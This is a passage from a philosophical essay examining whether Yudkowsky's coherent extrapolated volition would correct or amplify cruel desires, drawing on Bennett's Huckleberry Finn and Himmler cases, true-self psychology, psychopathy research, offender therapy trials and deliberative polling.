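In arithmetic, a column of figures has a correct total, so someone who checks it carefully has good reason to be confident. But unless there is also a correct answer about what to care about, Harriet's confidence shows only that she has stopped wondering. People can stop wondering because they are tired or have never met anyone who lives differently, and a sadist can be wholehearted too.

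Smith's systematic justification could also favour Harriet's wish, if her sadism conflicts with most of what she cares about. But it would do so because the wish fits with her other desires, not because it is second-order. Suppose a gentle father reads a business book and comes to wish he were ruthless. If we followed his wish just because it was second-order, we would make him ruthless, even though his gentleness fits better with most of what he cares about.

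### When a person's ideals are worse than their feelings

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) describes people whose moral principles are much worse than their feelings. One is Heinrich Himmler, who oversaw the Nazi concentration camps and the murder of millions of Jews and others. He told SS generals to be proud that they had seen a thousand corpses lying together and remained "decent fellows". When his doctor, Felix Kersten, protested that the killing would cause terrible suffering, Himmler agreed and said it would be a great burden for him to bear.

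Bennett argues that Himmler had a sincere but wicked morality, and that it overcame whatever sympathy he felt. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which Kersten thought were signs of a divided mind.

If Himmler had been more the person he wished he was, he might have kept some of his sympathy. He didn't want his men to become "heartless ruffians" or to have nervous breakdowns. Like Frankfurt's doctor, he seems to have wanted to have a feeling without acting on it. An extrapolated Himmler could still pity his victims, but he would kill them without hesitation or stomach trouble.

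Bennett's second example is Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian. Edwards argued that because God is infinitely excellent, any sin against him deserves infinite punishment. He wrote that the saints in heaven will watch the damned suffer, feel no pity for them and rejoice. If Edwards wished to resemble these saints, the clause would remove whatever pity he had, which Bennett suspects was little.

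The third is Huckleberry Finn, who in Mark Twain's novel travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man escaping slavery. Huck sincerely believes that helping Jim wrongs Miss Watson, who owns him. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, and Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he ever had. Two men looking for runaway slaves then ask whether the man on the raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't, and says "He's white". Afterwards he feels he has done wrong out of weakness.

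| Person | What he feels | Who he thinks he should be | What the clause would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred | Hatred of Steve | Someone who hates nobody | Make him spare Steve |
| Himmler | Some pity for his victims | Someone who carries out his policies whatever he feels | Make him kill with less hesitation |
| Huck | Sympathy for Jim | Someone who returns a runaway to his owner | Make him turn Jim in |

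Most of us would side with Fred's ideal over his feelings but with Huck's feelings over his ideal, yet the clause treats the two cases alike. Arbital, which refers to self-control instead of the person one wishes to be, has the same difficulty, since Huck could have turned Jim in with a little more self-control. It acknowledges that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others.

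A defender of CEV can reply that the clause is meant to work with the others. Himmler had false beliefs about Jews and race, and if the "knew more" clause removed them, he might give up his ideal too. This is a good reply, but his hatred might have come before those beliefs and might outlast them.

It is less clear that knowledge would help Huck. Miss Watson did legally own Jim, so Huck had the ordinary facts right. He needed to see that no one should be able to own a person. Bennett points out that all the reasons Huck could think of were reasons to turn Jim in. Only feeling sick about it held him back. If he had deliberated for another week, he might only have found more reasons to turn Jim in.

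In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) thinks Huck was better placed to question slavery than Bennett allows. Huck already disapproves of selling slaves away from their families, and he grew up in Missouri, which bordered a free state. An extrapolated Huck who thought harder could reason from his objection to breaking up families towards an objection to slavery. Clarke also discusses the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who argues that Huck has come to see Jim as a person without realising it. If she is right, a Huck with perfect self-knowledge would understand why he couldn't turn Jim in, and he might then change his principles.

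The answer may also depend on when we extrapolate Huck. Soon after lying to the men, he decides that trying to do right is too much trouble and from now on he will do whatever is handiest. He is then close to one of Frankfurt's wantons. He no longer wishes he were more conscientious, so the clause would leave his kindness to Jim alone. If we had extrapolated him a few hours earlier, the extrapolated Huck would have turned Jim in.

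Bennett's remedy is to check our principles against our sympathies. His example is the English poet Wilfred Owen, who was an enthusiastic soldier until he saw the First World War for himself. Carlsmith makes a similar point about ideals in general. Someone who learns that their ideal would mean losing something they cherish can take that as a reason to give up the ideal.

Bennett doesn't think sympathy should always win. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor should still let the doctor examine him. Clarke is more doubtful, arguing that Huck's principles influence his sympathies too much for them to be a reliable check on those principles. When Jim says he will have his children stolen out of slavery if he can't buy them, Huck feels sorry for their owner, not for the children. Near the end of the novel, Huck and Tom Sawyer hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's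 food, which badly damages his teeth, and fill the cabin where he is locked up with rats, snakes and spiders. An extrapolation that always followed Huck's feelings would protect Jim on the river but might not protect him from this treatment.

Bennett is sure that his own morality could change in ways he would be glad of afterwards. He can't say which of his principles are the bad ones, because he accepts them all. But being glad afterwards is no better a guide than Fred's horror was, since Himmler would probably also have been glad if his pity had stopped troubling him.

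### The belief in a good true self

Psychologists have studied why people readily side with the better side of someone who is internally divided. Many people believe in a "true self", the deepest and most authentic part of a person, and tend to think it is good. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested this belief in three studies. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two with 803 Americans, compared with 130 and 201 participants in the original studies.

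In the first study, people read about someone whose behaviour had changed for the better, for the worse or in a morally neutral way. They then said whether the change came from the person's true self or from a "surface self" made up of things learned from others. In the replication, each participant read four stories of each kind. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones.

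People attributed good changes to the true self more often than bad ones, but they still attributed about half of the bad changes to it. The pattern did not hold in every story. When a boss changed for the better, 44% of participants attributed the change to the boss's true self, compared with 59% when a boss changed for the worse.

In the second study, some of the changes were towards conservative values, such as from atheism to religion, and others were towards liberal ones, such as from sexism to belief in equality. Participants rated how far each change came from the person's true self on a nine-point scale. In the replication, the average ratings were:

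| Participants | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

In the third study, Newman and colleagues found that people favoured good behaviour whether a belief or a feeling had caused it. Lee and Feldman did not repeat that study, but its finding fits the way most of us react to Fred and Huck. We side with whichever we think is better, the person's ideals or their feelings, and then call it the real person.

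Observers' moral views also affect their judgements of what a person values and whether the person has been weak-willed, both of which matter for extrapolation. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) discuss earlier research showing these effects, which they trace to beliefs about the true self. Such beliefs may be why few readers think of Huck as weak-willed, although he thinks of himself that way.

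Joshua Knobe, one of the researchers, has also written about Mark Pierpont, a Christian who campaigned against homosexuality while struggling with his own attraction to men. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes Knobe's view that people will disagree about who Pierpont really is, depending on whether they think a gay life is valuable. It also quotes the writer Noah Millman, who thought that from Pierpont's own perspective, the real Pierpont was the one in conflict, because both the desire and the attempt to repress it came from him.

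If Pierpont wished to lose his attraction to men, Yudkowsky's clause would have us model him without it. Many people who are happy for Fred to lose his hatred would be appalled by this. They might say that Pierpont's wish depended on false beliefs about God or homosexuality. They may be right, but someone who shared Pierpont's religion would say that he had finally become himself.

These experiments help explain why the corrective reading is attractive, but they give it little support. They measured what observers believe about imaginary people, rather than what real people wish to be or would want after reflecting. Liberals and conservatives also gave different answers about the same changes, so their answers are poor evidence of what was deepest in the person who changed.

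Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is false. According to a commentary in Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, research suggests that people in many cultures believe the true self is good. Another contributor to Cognition and Culture points out that they believe this of other people as well as themselves, so vanity can't fully explain it. Perhaps they believe it because they have noticed that people often regret behaving badly and seldom regret behaving well. Experiments with invented characters can't tell us whether this is the reason.

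Related research bears on the replacement reading. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe experiments by Strohminger and Nichols in which people thought that a change in someone's moral traits would change the person more than a change in personality traits such as shyness. By this standard, taking away Fred's hatred is a large change to who he is. But the direction of the change seems to matter too. Tobia (2015) asked people about a man whose character changed after a head injury, and they were more inclined to call him the same person if he had gone from cruel to kind than the reverse. Tobia's participants would probably say that Fred would still be Fred without his hatred, but that Huck would not really be Huck if he turned Jim in.

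Asking people which of their own desires they would like to lose would give better evidence for the corrective reading. Lee and Feldman note that people generally see their true selves as morally good. Many people therefore probably want to live up to that picture. This is some reason to expect that most people have ideals for the clause to apply to, but not that those ideals are good, since Himmler also wanted to be decent.

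## A violent offender

Whether extrapolation would stop a violent man from hurting people depends largely on why he does it. Four men could have the same convictions for assault and want quite different things:

- Alan believes that Pete, his sister's boyfriend, has been hitting her, and plans to beat him up to make him stop. Pete has never touched her.
- Leo hits people who insult him. He is sorry within minutes and wishes he had a cooler temper.
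- Victor collects debts for a loan shark and beats people who don't pay. He gets no pleasure from it, but it doesn't bother him either.
- Ray enjoys hurting people. He likes this about himself and would not want to lose it.

### What each man would want

If Alan learns the truth about Pete, he will leave Pete alone. Unlike the man who thinks his neighbour is poisoning him, Alan would believe his sister if she told him he was wrong. But if another man has been hitting her, a fully informed Alan would know who it was and might beat that man instead. More thinking could then help, because Alan might realise that a beating would put his sister in more danger and that she would be safer staying with him. Becoming more like the person he wishes he were would not help, since he is proud of being a man who protects his family.

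Leo already knows that he will regret hitting people. Some facts might calm him down, for example that the stranger who barged into him had tripped, but he also hits people who really have insulted him. He needs time more than information. If we gave a model of Leo an hour to think between the insult and the punch, it would walk away.

Leo's wish for a cooler temper supports the same conclusion. His regret alone would not be enough, just as Fred's horror at his plan to kill Steve was not enough. But Leo almost always wishes he were calmer, except during the few seconds when he is hitting somebody.

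Whether extrapolation would lead Victor to give up violence depends on whether violence gets him what he wants. Suppose he values what he earns from a beating at 100 and a prison sentence at −2,000. If he thinks each beating carries a 2% chance of prison, he values it at 100 − 0.02 × 2,000 = 60. If the real chance is 10%, a beating is worth −100 to him, and a better-informed Victor would stop. If the real chance is 1%, it is worth 80, and he would have even more reason to carry on. Greater intelligence might help him find a safer job or choose debtors who are afraid to call the police.

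Like the autocrats in the essay on Vladimir Putin's volition, Victor would probably give up violence if he no longer needed it, for example if he had all the money he wanted. But he might do so without caring what happened to his victims, and he could go back to violence if he ran short of money again.

Ray knows that his victims suffer, and their suffering is what he enjoys. Like Gibbard's Caligula, he has made no mistake that facts or logic would correct, and more intelligence would only make him harder to catch. If he sometimes holds back out of pity and despises himself for it, making him more like the man he wishes he were would remove the pity.

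| Offender | Added knowledge | More thinking | The wish to be different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan, who has a false belief | Spares Pete, but may attack the real culprit | May find a better way to protect his sister | Changes nothing |
| Leo, who acts on impulse | Changes little | Walks away | Calms his temper |
| Victor, who uses violence as a means | Stops or carries on, depending on whether it pays | Makes money more skilfully, with or without violence | Changes nothing |
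| Ray, who enjoys violence | Changes little | Harder to catch | Removes any pity he has |

Ray could still change if we let a model of him live for another thirty years. He might calm down with age, as many violent men do, or fall in love with somebody who hated fighting. But he could change in these ways without discovering that he had been wrong, just as a man can lose his taste for whisky without discovering that his earlier drinking was a mistake. If we called the older Ray's wishes the younger Ray's volition, we would be relying on what usually happens to men as they age.

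Most real offenders have mixed motives. Ray may tell himself that his victims deserve it, and if that belief is part of his enjoyment, he is a little like Alan. Leo may quite like winning a fight. Even a man who knows himself well may not know how much of his violence comes from each motive, so whoever extrapolated his volition would have to find out by changing one thing at a time in their model of him.

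### Would an informed psychopath choose to care?

In online debates about CEV, people often bring up psychopaths. One participant argued that an intelligent, well-informed psychopath has completely different values from other people and would keep them after any amount of reflection. He also claimed that no value would be common to everyone in the world, even if they were all smarter and better informed.

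The best reply comes from Yudkowsky, who asks in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* whether a fully informed psychopath would take a pill that cured his psychopathy. If he would, he still has something in common with the rest of us. Yudkowsky says that if he learned that brain damage had reduced his own ability to care about people, he would take a pill to repair it. He allows that some psychopaths might refuse.

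This reply requires only that the psychopath would choose to care about people, not that he already does. Victor might, for example, notice that people who care about each other have closer friendships and happier marriages, and decide that he would like these things too. He would take the pill as a means to something he already wanted, but afterwards he would care about people for their own sake. In this way, reasoning about means could give someone a new intrinsic desire.

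It isn't a reliable way, though. If Victor cared about his debtors, he would lose his job and feel guilty about the people he has already beaten. A second pill that only made him better at pretending to care might get him the friends and the marriage and let him keep his job. Ray wouldn't take either pill.

A commenter objected that Yudkowsky would want the pill only because he already cares about people, and that someone who didn't care would have no such motive. Yudkowsky answered that he had said "damaged", not "missing". He imagined that he, as he is now, learned that he cared less than other humans do. He would want the repair because he values humanity and doesn't want to drift away from it. This explains why someone with a weakened concern for others might want to strengthen it. It is a weaker explanation of why someone with no concern would want to gain it, unless he has some other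 wish to be like everyone else.

Another commenter asked whether the argument also works in the other direction. Suppose you learn that you care about others far more than most people do. If you want to be like most people, you should apparently take a pill to care less. Most kind people would refuse, which suggests that they want to be kind more than they want to be normal. A psychopath could likewise want to stay detached more than he wants to be normal.

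Other commenters thought that plenty of ordinary people would take a pill that made them psychopaths, at least if it did not affect their social lives. If so, people's choices of pill could count against kindness as well as for it. One man said that he took so much pleasure in other people that without it he would "necessarily be someone else", and he wasn't sure he cared whether that person was happy. A psychopath might feel the same about the kind man who would exist after he took Yudkowsky's pill.

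### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Nobody can offer psychopaths the pill, but psychologists have studied what psychopaths know about morality. If they hurt people because they don't understand that it is wrong, they might change if they "knew more", but knowing more may make little difference if they already understand this.

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include a lack of empathy and guilt, dishonesty and impulsiveness. To diagnose it in offenders, clinicians usually score a checklist from interviews and records. The diagnosis covers men like Victor, who don't care about their victims, and some men with Leo's lack of restraint. People can fit the diagnosis without enjoying cruelty, so we can learn less about Ray from research on psychopaths.

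Early experiments suggested that psychopaths could not tell moral rules from conventions. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) gives the examples of wearing pyjamas in a restaurant and hitting a waiter for no reason. Most adults see an important difference, but adult psychopaths typically judged such acts equally forbidden.

They may have had a motive for answering like this, since a prisoner who wants to seem reformed might call everything forbidden. Aharoni and colleagues, in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012), therefore gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the task, which left less room for such tactics. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict their performance, but some narrower features of psychopathy did, as did unrelated things such as IQ. The researchers concluded that there was too little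 evidence to say psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong, which is weaker than saying that they do know.

Cima and colleagues, who made the stronger claim, compared 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders, all from a Dutch forensic psychiatric hospital, with 35 men who had no convictions. The men read 21 dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. All three groups were more willing to cause harm from a distance than with their own hands, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. The groups also gave similar answers when asked directly how important it is to keep promises or not to steal.

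With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In four of the eleven dilemmas about hurting one person up close to benefit others, the psychopaths agreed to it 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the other men.

The men were also asked "Would you do it?", which is different from asking whether it would be wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* describes a study of 102 students that separated the two questions. Psychopathic traits predicted what the students said they would do, but not what they judged acceptable. This is better support than the Dutch result for the idea that psychopaths know right from wrong, although students with some psychopathic traits may differ a good deal from violent offenders.

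Cima and colleagues used the men's crimes and flat emotional reactions to infer that the psychopaths did not care, but did not measure this directly. Their evidence included a stress test in which the psychopaths' levels of the hormone cortisol did not rise significantly. A man who stays calm under stress might still care about other people.

Larger bodies of evidence point to small differences. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, and at 0.10 with less developed reasons for moral choices. It therefore accounted for less than 3% of the variation in people's decisions and about 1% of the variation in their reasoning. The unusual decisions mostly reflected a greater willingness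 to kill one person to save several, which some philosophers would call the right answer.

Where psychopaths do differ, they often seem to give less weight to the victim. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 20 psychopathic offenders with 25 others and found that the psychopaths were more lenient only about people who had hurt somebody by accident. Most of us know that an accident isn't deliberate but still feel that something bad has happened to the victim. Someone without this feeling would find the accident easier to excuse, even if he understood the facts equally well.

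Some of these differences may disappear with age. An article from the psychologists' society SPSP reports that juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits show a wider range of abnormalities in moral reasoning than adults do. Their reasoning may mature, or they may just get better at giving acceptable answers. If we let a model of a young Victor grow up, we would face the same uncertainty about any moral views he expressed, unless we could inspect his motives.

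### Knowing what fear is like

A man can know that an act is wrong in the sense that he knows other people call it wrong. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, argues that psychopaths who make moral judgements are trying to report what ordinary people think, because their answers come close to other people's but they plainly give other people's welfare no weight when they decide what to do.

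*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked American online workers separately about their own standards and society's. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits both understood society's standards less well and had different standards of their own. Extrapolation could correct their understanding of society's standards without making them adopt those standards.

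Finlay also distinguishes failing to share other people's emotions from failing to understand them. A psychopath may know that his victim is frightened in the way that someone blind from birth knows that the sky is blue. In that case, he still has something to learn. If "knew more" includes knowing what it is like to be terrified, we might hope that Victor would put down the baseball bat once he knew.

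But giving him this knowledge might require giving him a capacity for fear that he has never had, not just adding a fact. Rosati's worry about the woman who lacks empathy would then apply here too, and the kinder Victor might be someone whose wishes the actual Victor has no reason to follow.

Understanding may also fail to produce concern. Finlay points out that a person can know exactly what someone else's emotion is like without sharing it. A torturer, for example, needs some idea of what his victim dreads. If Ray knew more precisely how frightened people were when he cornered them, he would probably enjoy it more.

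A better imagination might benefit Victor in another way. Finlay notes that psychopaths tend to be reckless as well as callous, and suggests that both traits arise because they can't vividly picture how other people, or their own future selves, would feel in circumstances that aren't present. If we repaired this ability in Victor, he would picture more clearly both a debtor's broken hand and his own ten years in a cell. He might stop because of the debtor or only because of the cell, and we couldn't tell which by watching him.

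### Giving violent men time to think

Nobody can extrapolate a real offender's volition, but researchers have taught young men to reflect before they act and tracked their arrests and returns to detention. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow?*, Heller, Shah and colleagues (2015) report three randomised trials in Chicago. Two of them, in 2009–10 and 2013–15, tested Becoming a Man, a programme for disadvantaged young people. Taking part reduced arrests by 28–35% and arrests for violent crime by 45–50% during the programme. In the third trial, a partly similar programme in a juvenile detention centre reduced the rate at which young people returned there by 21%.

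The idea behind the research is that everyone handles many situations automatically, and this usually works. But disadvantaged young people face more varied situations, so their automatic responses are more likely to be wrong. A boy who has learned to stand up to anyone who challenges him on the street may do the same when a teacher tells him to sit down.

Heller and colleagues found no evidence that the programmes worked by improving self-control, social skills or emotional intelligence. They found some support for the view that the programmes helped young people slow down and ask whether their first reaction suited the situation, though they describe their data on this question as "not ideal". If they are right, the young people resembled Leo, who already has reasons not to hit anyone but acts before he has considered them.

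*Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023) reports that the effect on arrests shrank soon after Becoming a Man ended and was no longer statistically significant. If the young people had come to dislike violence for its own sake, we might have expected the effect to last longer. They may instead have learned a habit of pausing that they needed to keep practicing. We could give a model of Leo time to think before every decision for the rest of his life, but the real Leo has to remember to pause when he is already angry.

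Blattman and colleagues tested the effects of therapy and cash on 999 men in Monrovia, Liberia. The men were involved in crime and violence and were 25 years old on average. About half of them, chosen by public draw, received eight weeks of group therapy, with sessions of three or four hours three times a week. Most of the therapy leaders had once been criminals or members of armed groups. About half of all the men, chosen by a second draw, received $200 in cash, so each man received therapy, cash, both or neither.

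The men received a version of cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people notice harmful automatic thoughts and practise different responses. They learned to plan ahead, manage anger and deal with threatening situations. They also practised living as ordinary members of society and seeing themselves that way, which is an unusual aim for this kind of therapy.

*Reducing Crime and Violence* (Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan, 2017) reported the results after a year, and the later paper added results after ten years. The researchers combined drug selling, stealing, fighting, carrying a weapon, arrests, hostile attitudes and domestic abuse into one index of antisocial behaviour. This table shows how each group differed from the men who received neither therapy nor cash, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically vary. A negative number means less antisocial behaviour.

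| What the men received | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Cash | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
| Therapy and cash | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

After a year, the men who had received both therapy and cash committed 40% fewer thefts and robberies than the men who had received neither, and were 44% less likely to sell drugs. The ten-year result for therapy alone narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and none of the results for cash alone were significant. The lasting effects surprised experts. Blattman and colleagues asked scholars who had cited the earlier study to predict the ten-year results, and almost all of the 30 who replied expected therapy alone to have no effect.

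All these results rely on the men's own reports, because Liberia has no suitable official crime records. Men who had spent eight weeks learning to see themselves as respectable might have been less willing to admit to a robbery. The researchers did work hard to find the men again, and after ten years they interviewed 93% of those still alive.

The trial is relevant to men like Victor as well as men like Leo, because it covered robbery and drug dealing, which people do largely for money. The benefits were concentrated among the men at the highest risk to begin with. If these men had offended only because they were poor, cash alone might have reduced crime. But the cash was a weak test of what Victor would do if he were rich, because it raised the men's incomes for only a few months. Many used it to start small businesses, most of which soon failed through theft, bad luck or seizure by the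 authorities.

Adding cash helped the therapy's effects last through the first year, and Blattman and colleagues suggest this was because the money gave men more time to practise their new way of life. A man could dress decently, feed himself and avoid sleeping on the street while he got used to not being a criminal. This resembles gradual development more than inserting a belief, because the men had to live differently for a while before the change became stable.

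The training in how to see oneself is the part of these trials closest to "were more the people we wished we were". If a Liberian robber already wished to be respectable, the therapy helped him follow his own ideal. If the group leaders gave him that ideal, they changed him by a standard he did not have when he arrived. The men's results would look the same in both cases, but in the second we would have less reason to say that he had wanted this all along.

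A change in behavior also does not show that someone's intrinsic desires have changed. A man who has stopped robbing people may have lost the wish to, may still have it and resist it, or may have concluded that robbery isn't worth the risk. We could learn more by asking how he feels when somebody else beats up his old rival. If he had come to care about people, he would be sorry, but if he had only learned to stay out of trouble, he might be delighted. The Liberian index included hostile attitudes as well as crimes, but it could not show whether the men had come to care about their former victims for the victims' own sake.

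### A treatment that may have made psychopaths worse

A 1992 study by Rice, Harris and Cormier seems to support the amplifying reading. The researchers compared men who had been in a therapeutic community at a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Canada with similar offenders who had not. Patients in the community spent much of their time in intensive groups and were largely responsible for treating one another. After release, the treated psychopaths committed more violence than the untreated psychopaths, whereas the other treated patients committed less than their untreated counterparts.

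One explanation the researchers offered was that all the patients had learned to read other people's feelings and talk about their own, but the psychopaths used these skills to manipulate people. We would expect the same of Victor if he understood people better but still didn't care about them.

Critics have pointed out that nobody assigned the men to treatment at random, so the two groups of psychopaths may have differed from the start. The hospital also forced patients to take part, and its methods, which included LSD and naked group sessions, have little in common with modern therapy. The study measured reoffending, which doesn't show whether a man came out more violent because he had learned to exploit people or because he was angry about how the hospital had treated him.

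## Other people: growing up together, combining wishes and excluding cruel ones

The Canadian patients spent much of their time with other offenders, which may partly explain why the psychopaths among them did badly. Company matters for extrapolation too, because Yudkowsky's formula is about people who "had grown up farther together". Victor would probably want different things after spending the next fifty years among loan sharks than after spending them among nurses.

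Yudkowsky gives two reasons for modelling people together rather than alone. People influence each other, so a model that left this out would get their future wishes wrong. He also wanted to capture the social forces that make people nicer. He points out that within living memory, black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus. Years of protest and argument changed that, and someone thinking alone would have encountered neither.

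Since company can also make people worse, he let the extrapolation leave out some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television show. Humanity's extrapolated volition would decide which ones to leave out. But the people deciding would have grown up among other people, so their choice would depend on the influences they had already had.

### When discussion hardens views and when it softens them

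In 1970, the psychologists David Myers and George Bishop sorted American high-school students into groups by how racially prejudiced they were, and had them discuss racial issues. After the discussions, the prejudiced groups were more prejudiced and the less prejudiced groups were even less so. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered about sixty people from two Colorado cities to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. Groups from liberal Boulder moved to the left and groups from conservative Colorado Springs moved to the right, even in their anonymous answers.

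Sunstein, a legal scholar, calls this pattern the law of group polarisation. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, summarise the two causes he gives. One is that the group hears mostly one side's arguments. If five people out of six think that prisons are too comfortable, most of the reasons they hear will be for making prisons harsher. The other is that people compare themselves with the rest of the group and adjust their views to fit in. Neither cause depends on whether the shared view is right, so discussion could make cruel people crueller as well as kind people kinder.

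Fishkin and colleagues designed an event to avoid both causes. "America in One Room" brought 526 registered voters, chosen to represent the country, to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 stayed at home and answered the same questions. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in randomly assigned groups of about 13. Experts with opposing views had checked the briefing papers, moderators raised arguments on both sides, and panels of experts who disagreed with each other took the groups' questions. Participants gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires, so nobody had to vote in front of the others.

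Republicans and Democrats started sharply divided on 26 of the 47 proposals. By the end of the weekend they had moved closer together on 22 of these, and 19 of the shifts were statistically significant. Among Republicans, support for taking in fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Among Democrats, support for a government-funded savings bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21%. People also felt warmer towards the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings barely changed.

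Larry Diamond, one of the researchers, told Stanford News (2021) that the participants had developed empathy as they got to know one another. Facts alone might not have had this effect. Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier events of this kind, some people received only the information, and they changed their opinions little or not at all. This supports Yudkowsky's decision to list growing up together separately from knowing more.

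The changes of opinion mostly did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each participant's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), and asked the questions again in July 2020.

| Subject | Before the weekend | At the end of it | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
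| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All five subjects | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

By July, the participants' views had largely returned to where they started, and the remaining effect seemed to disappear when the researchers compared participants with the control group. However, the two groups still voted differently a year later.

Suppose a man wanted fewer refugees before a weekend of moderated discussion, more after it, and fewer again by the following July. His volition could be what he wanted while the arguments were fresh, and Fishkin and colleagues think public consultations should use answers given at that point. Or it could be what he wanted once he was back among his friends, during a bitter election campaign. To get the first answer from fifty years of modelled development, whoever ran the model would have to keep him in well-moderated discussions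 the whole time, and would therefore be choosing his company for him.

We also can't infer from the weekend what the same treatment would do to someone like Ray, who enjoys hurting people, because the participants were arguing about taxes, visas and treaties.

### Do hatreds cancel out?

After extrapolating each person's wishes, we still have to combine them. Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect cruel wishes to lose at this stage even if many people still have them. He says Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone. Hatreds work against one another because they have different targets, while goodwill towards everyone adds up.

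We can check this with three towns of 100 people each. Everyone in town A wants to burn town B's crops, everyone in B wants to burn C's, and everyone in C wants to burn A's. Each person counts as +1 for a proposal they support and −1 for one they oppose.

| Proposal | Town A | Town B | Town C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn B's crops | +100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Burn C's crops | 0 | +100 | −100 | 0 |
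| Burn A's crops | −100 | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| Dig wells for all three towns | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

The towns would get their wells and keep their crops. But if A and B both hated C, burning C's crops would score +100, because their wishes would add 200 and C's would subtract 100. Hatreds cancel out only when they have different targets, and members of a majority have often hated the same minority.

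It helps to count how strongly people feel. If everyone in C minds losing their crops five times as much as the others want to burn them, the total is 200 − 500 = −300, and the crops are safe. Yudkowsky's original rules did count strength, so a weak, muddled preference in 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one in 10%. They also made it easier to block an action than to get one approved. Later in the same paper, he decided the procedure might not include these rules, because requiring so much agreement could make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

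### A cruel majority

Yudkowsky also answers the objection that most people are "rotten bastards", whose extrapolated wishes would be no better than their present ones. He replies that anyone who says this must be comparing them with a better kind of person, and that this idea came from a human brain. Extrapolation works with the part of a person that recoils from a nasty outcome, so somebody who is disgusted by humanity already has the kind of wish it needs.

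This is a good answer about the critic, but it doesn't show that the people he is complaining about share his disgust. Yudkowsky then supposes that they don't, and that only 20% of people are nice or would become nice if extrapolated. That 20% might account for all the famous examples of kindness, because people like to retell those stories and we hear much less about everyone else.

The other 80% would be too selfish to vote for their own suffering. But they might vote for a rule that let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. The majority would lose nothing, and the victims could not vote against it because they would not exist yet. The majority might also vote to exclude the 20% from future decisions, or to make them grow up selfish too. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility".

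Arbital has a similar example, in which 90% of people want to own artificial people as slaves and would enjoy it so much that even strong objections from the other 10% could not outweigh their wishes. But the same article predicts that once a superintelligent AI is running things, few people would gain much from hurting animals, so a small group who strongly objected should be able to protect them. The two cases differ in how much the majority enjoys having power over others. If most people who do harm are like Victor, who is violent only for money, a determined minority could stop them once everyone was rich, but if most are like Ray, wealth would give them more opportunities to do harm.

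### Would people agree if they reflected?

A cruel majority would be less worrying if people's values became kinder and more alike as they reflected. Smith expected all fully rational people to agree about what anyone has reason to do. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that we shouldn't count on such convergence.

They accept that people already agree on a great deal, but think this agreement is weak evidence. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth, partly because these are useful for almost any goal. Once people have plenty of both, they may want very different things. People also conform because it benefits them. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

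Hardly anyone has reflected much yet, so people whose wishes are similar now could still grow far apart as they reflect more. Similarly, two people who walk 10 metres from the same spot in any direction will still be close together, but if they walk 100 miles, even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart.

This comparison assumes that the walkers have no common destination. Two people climbing the only hill in sight will get closer together, and reflection may be like this if there are moral truths to discover. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that such truths would make people's beliefs more likely to converge, but they think the correct morality might seem so alien that people would not want to act on it. If there are no such truths, they see little reason for people to end up with the same values, since people start from different intuitions and have different ideas about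 how to reflect.

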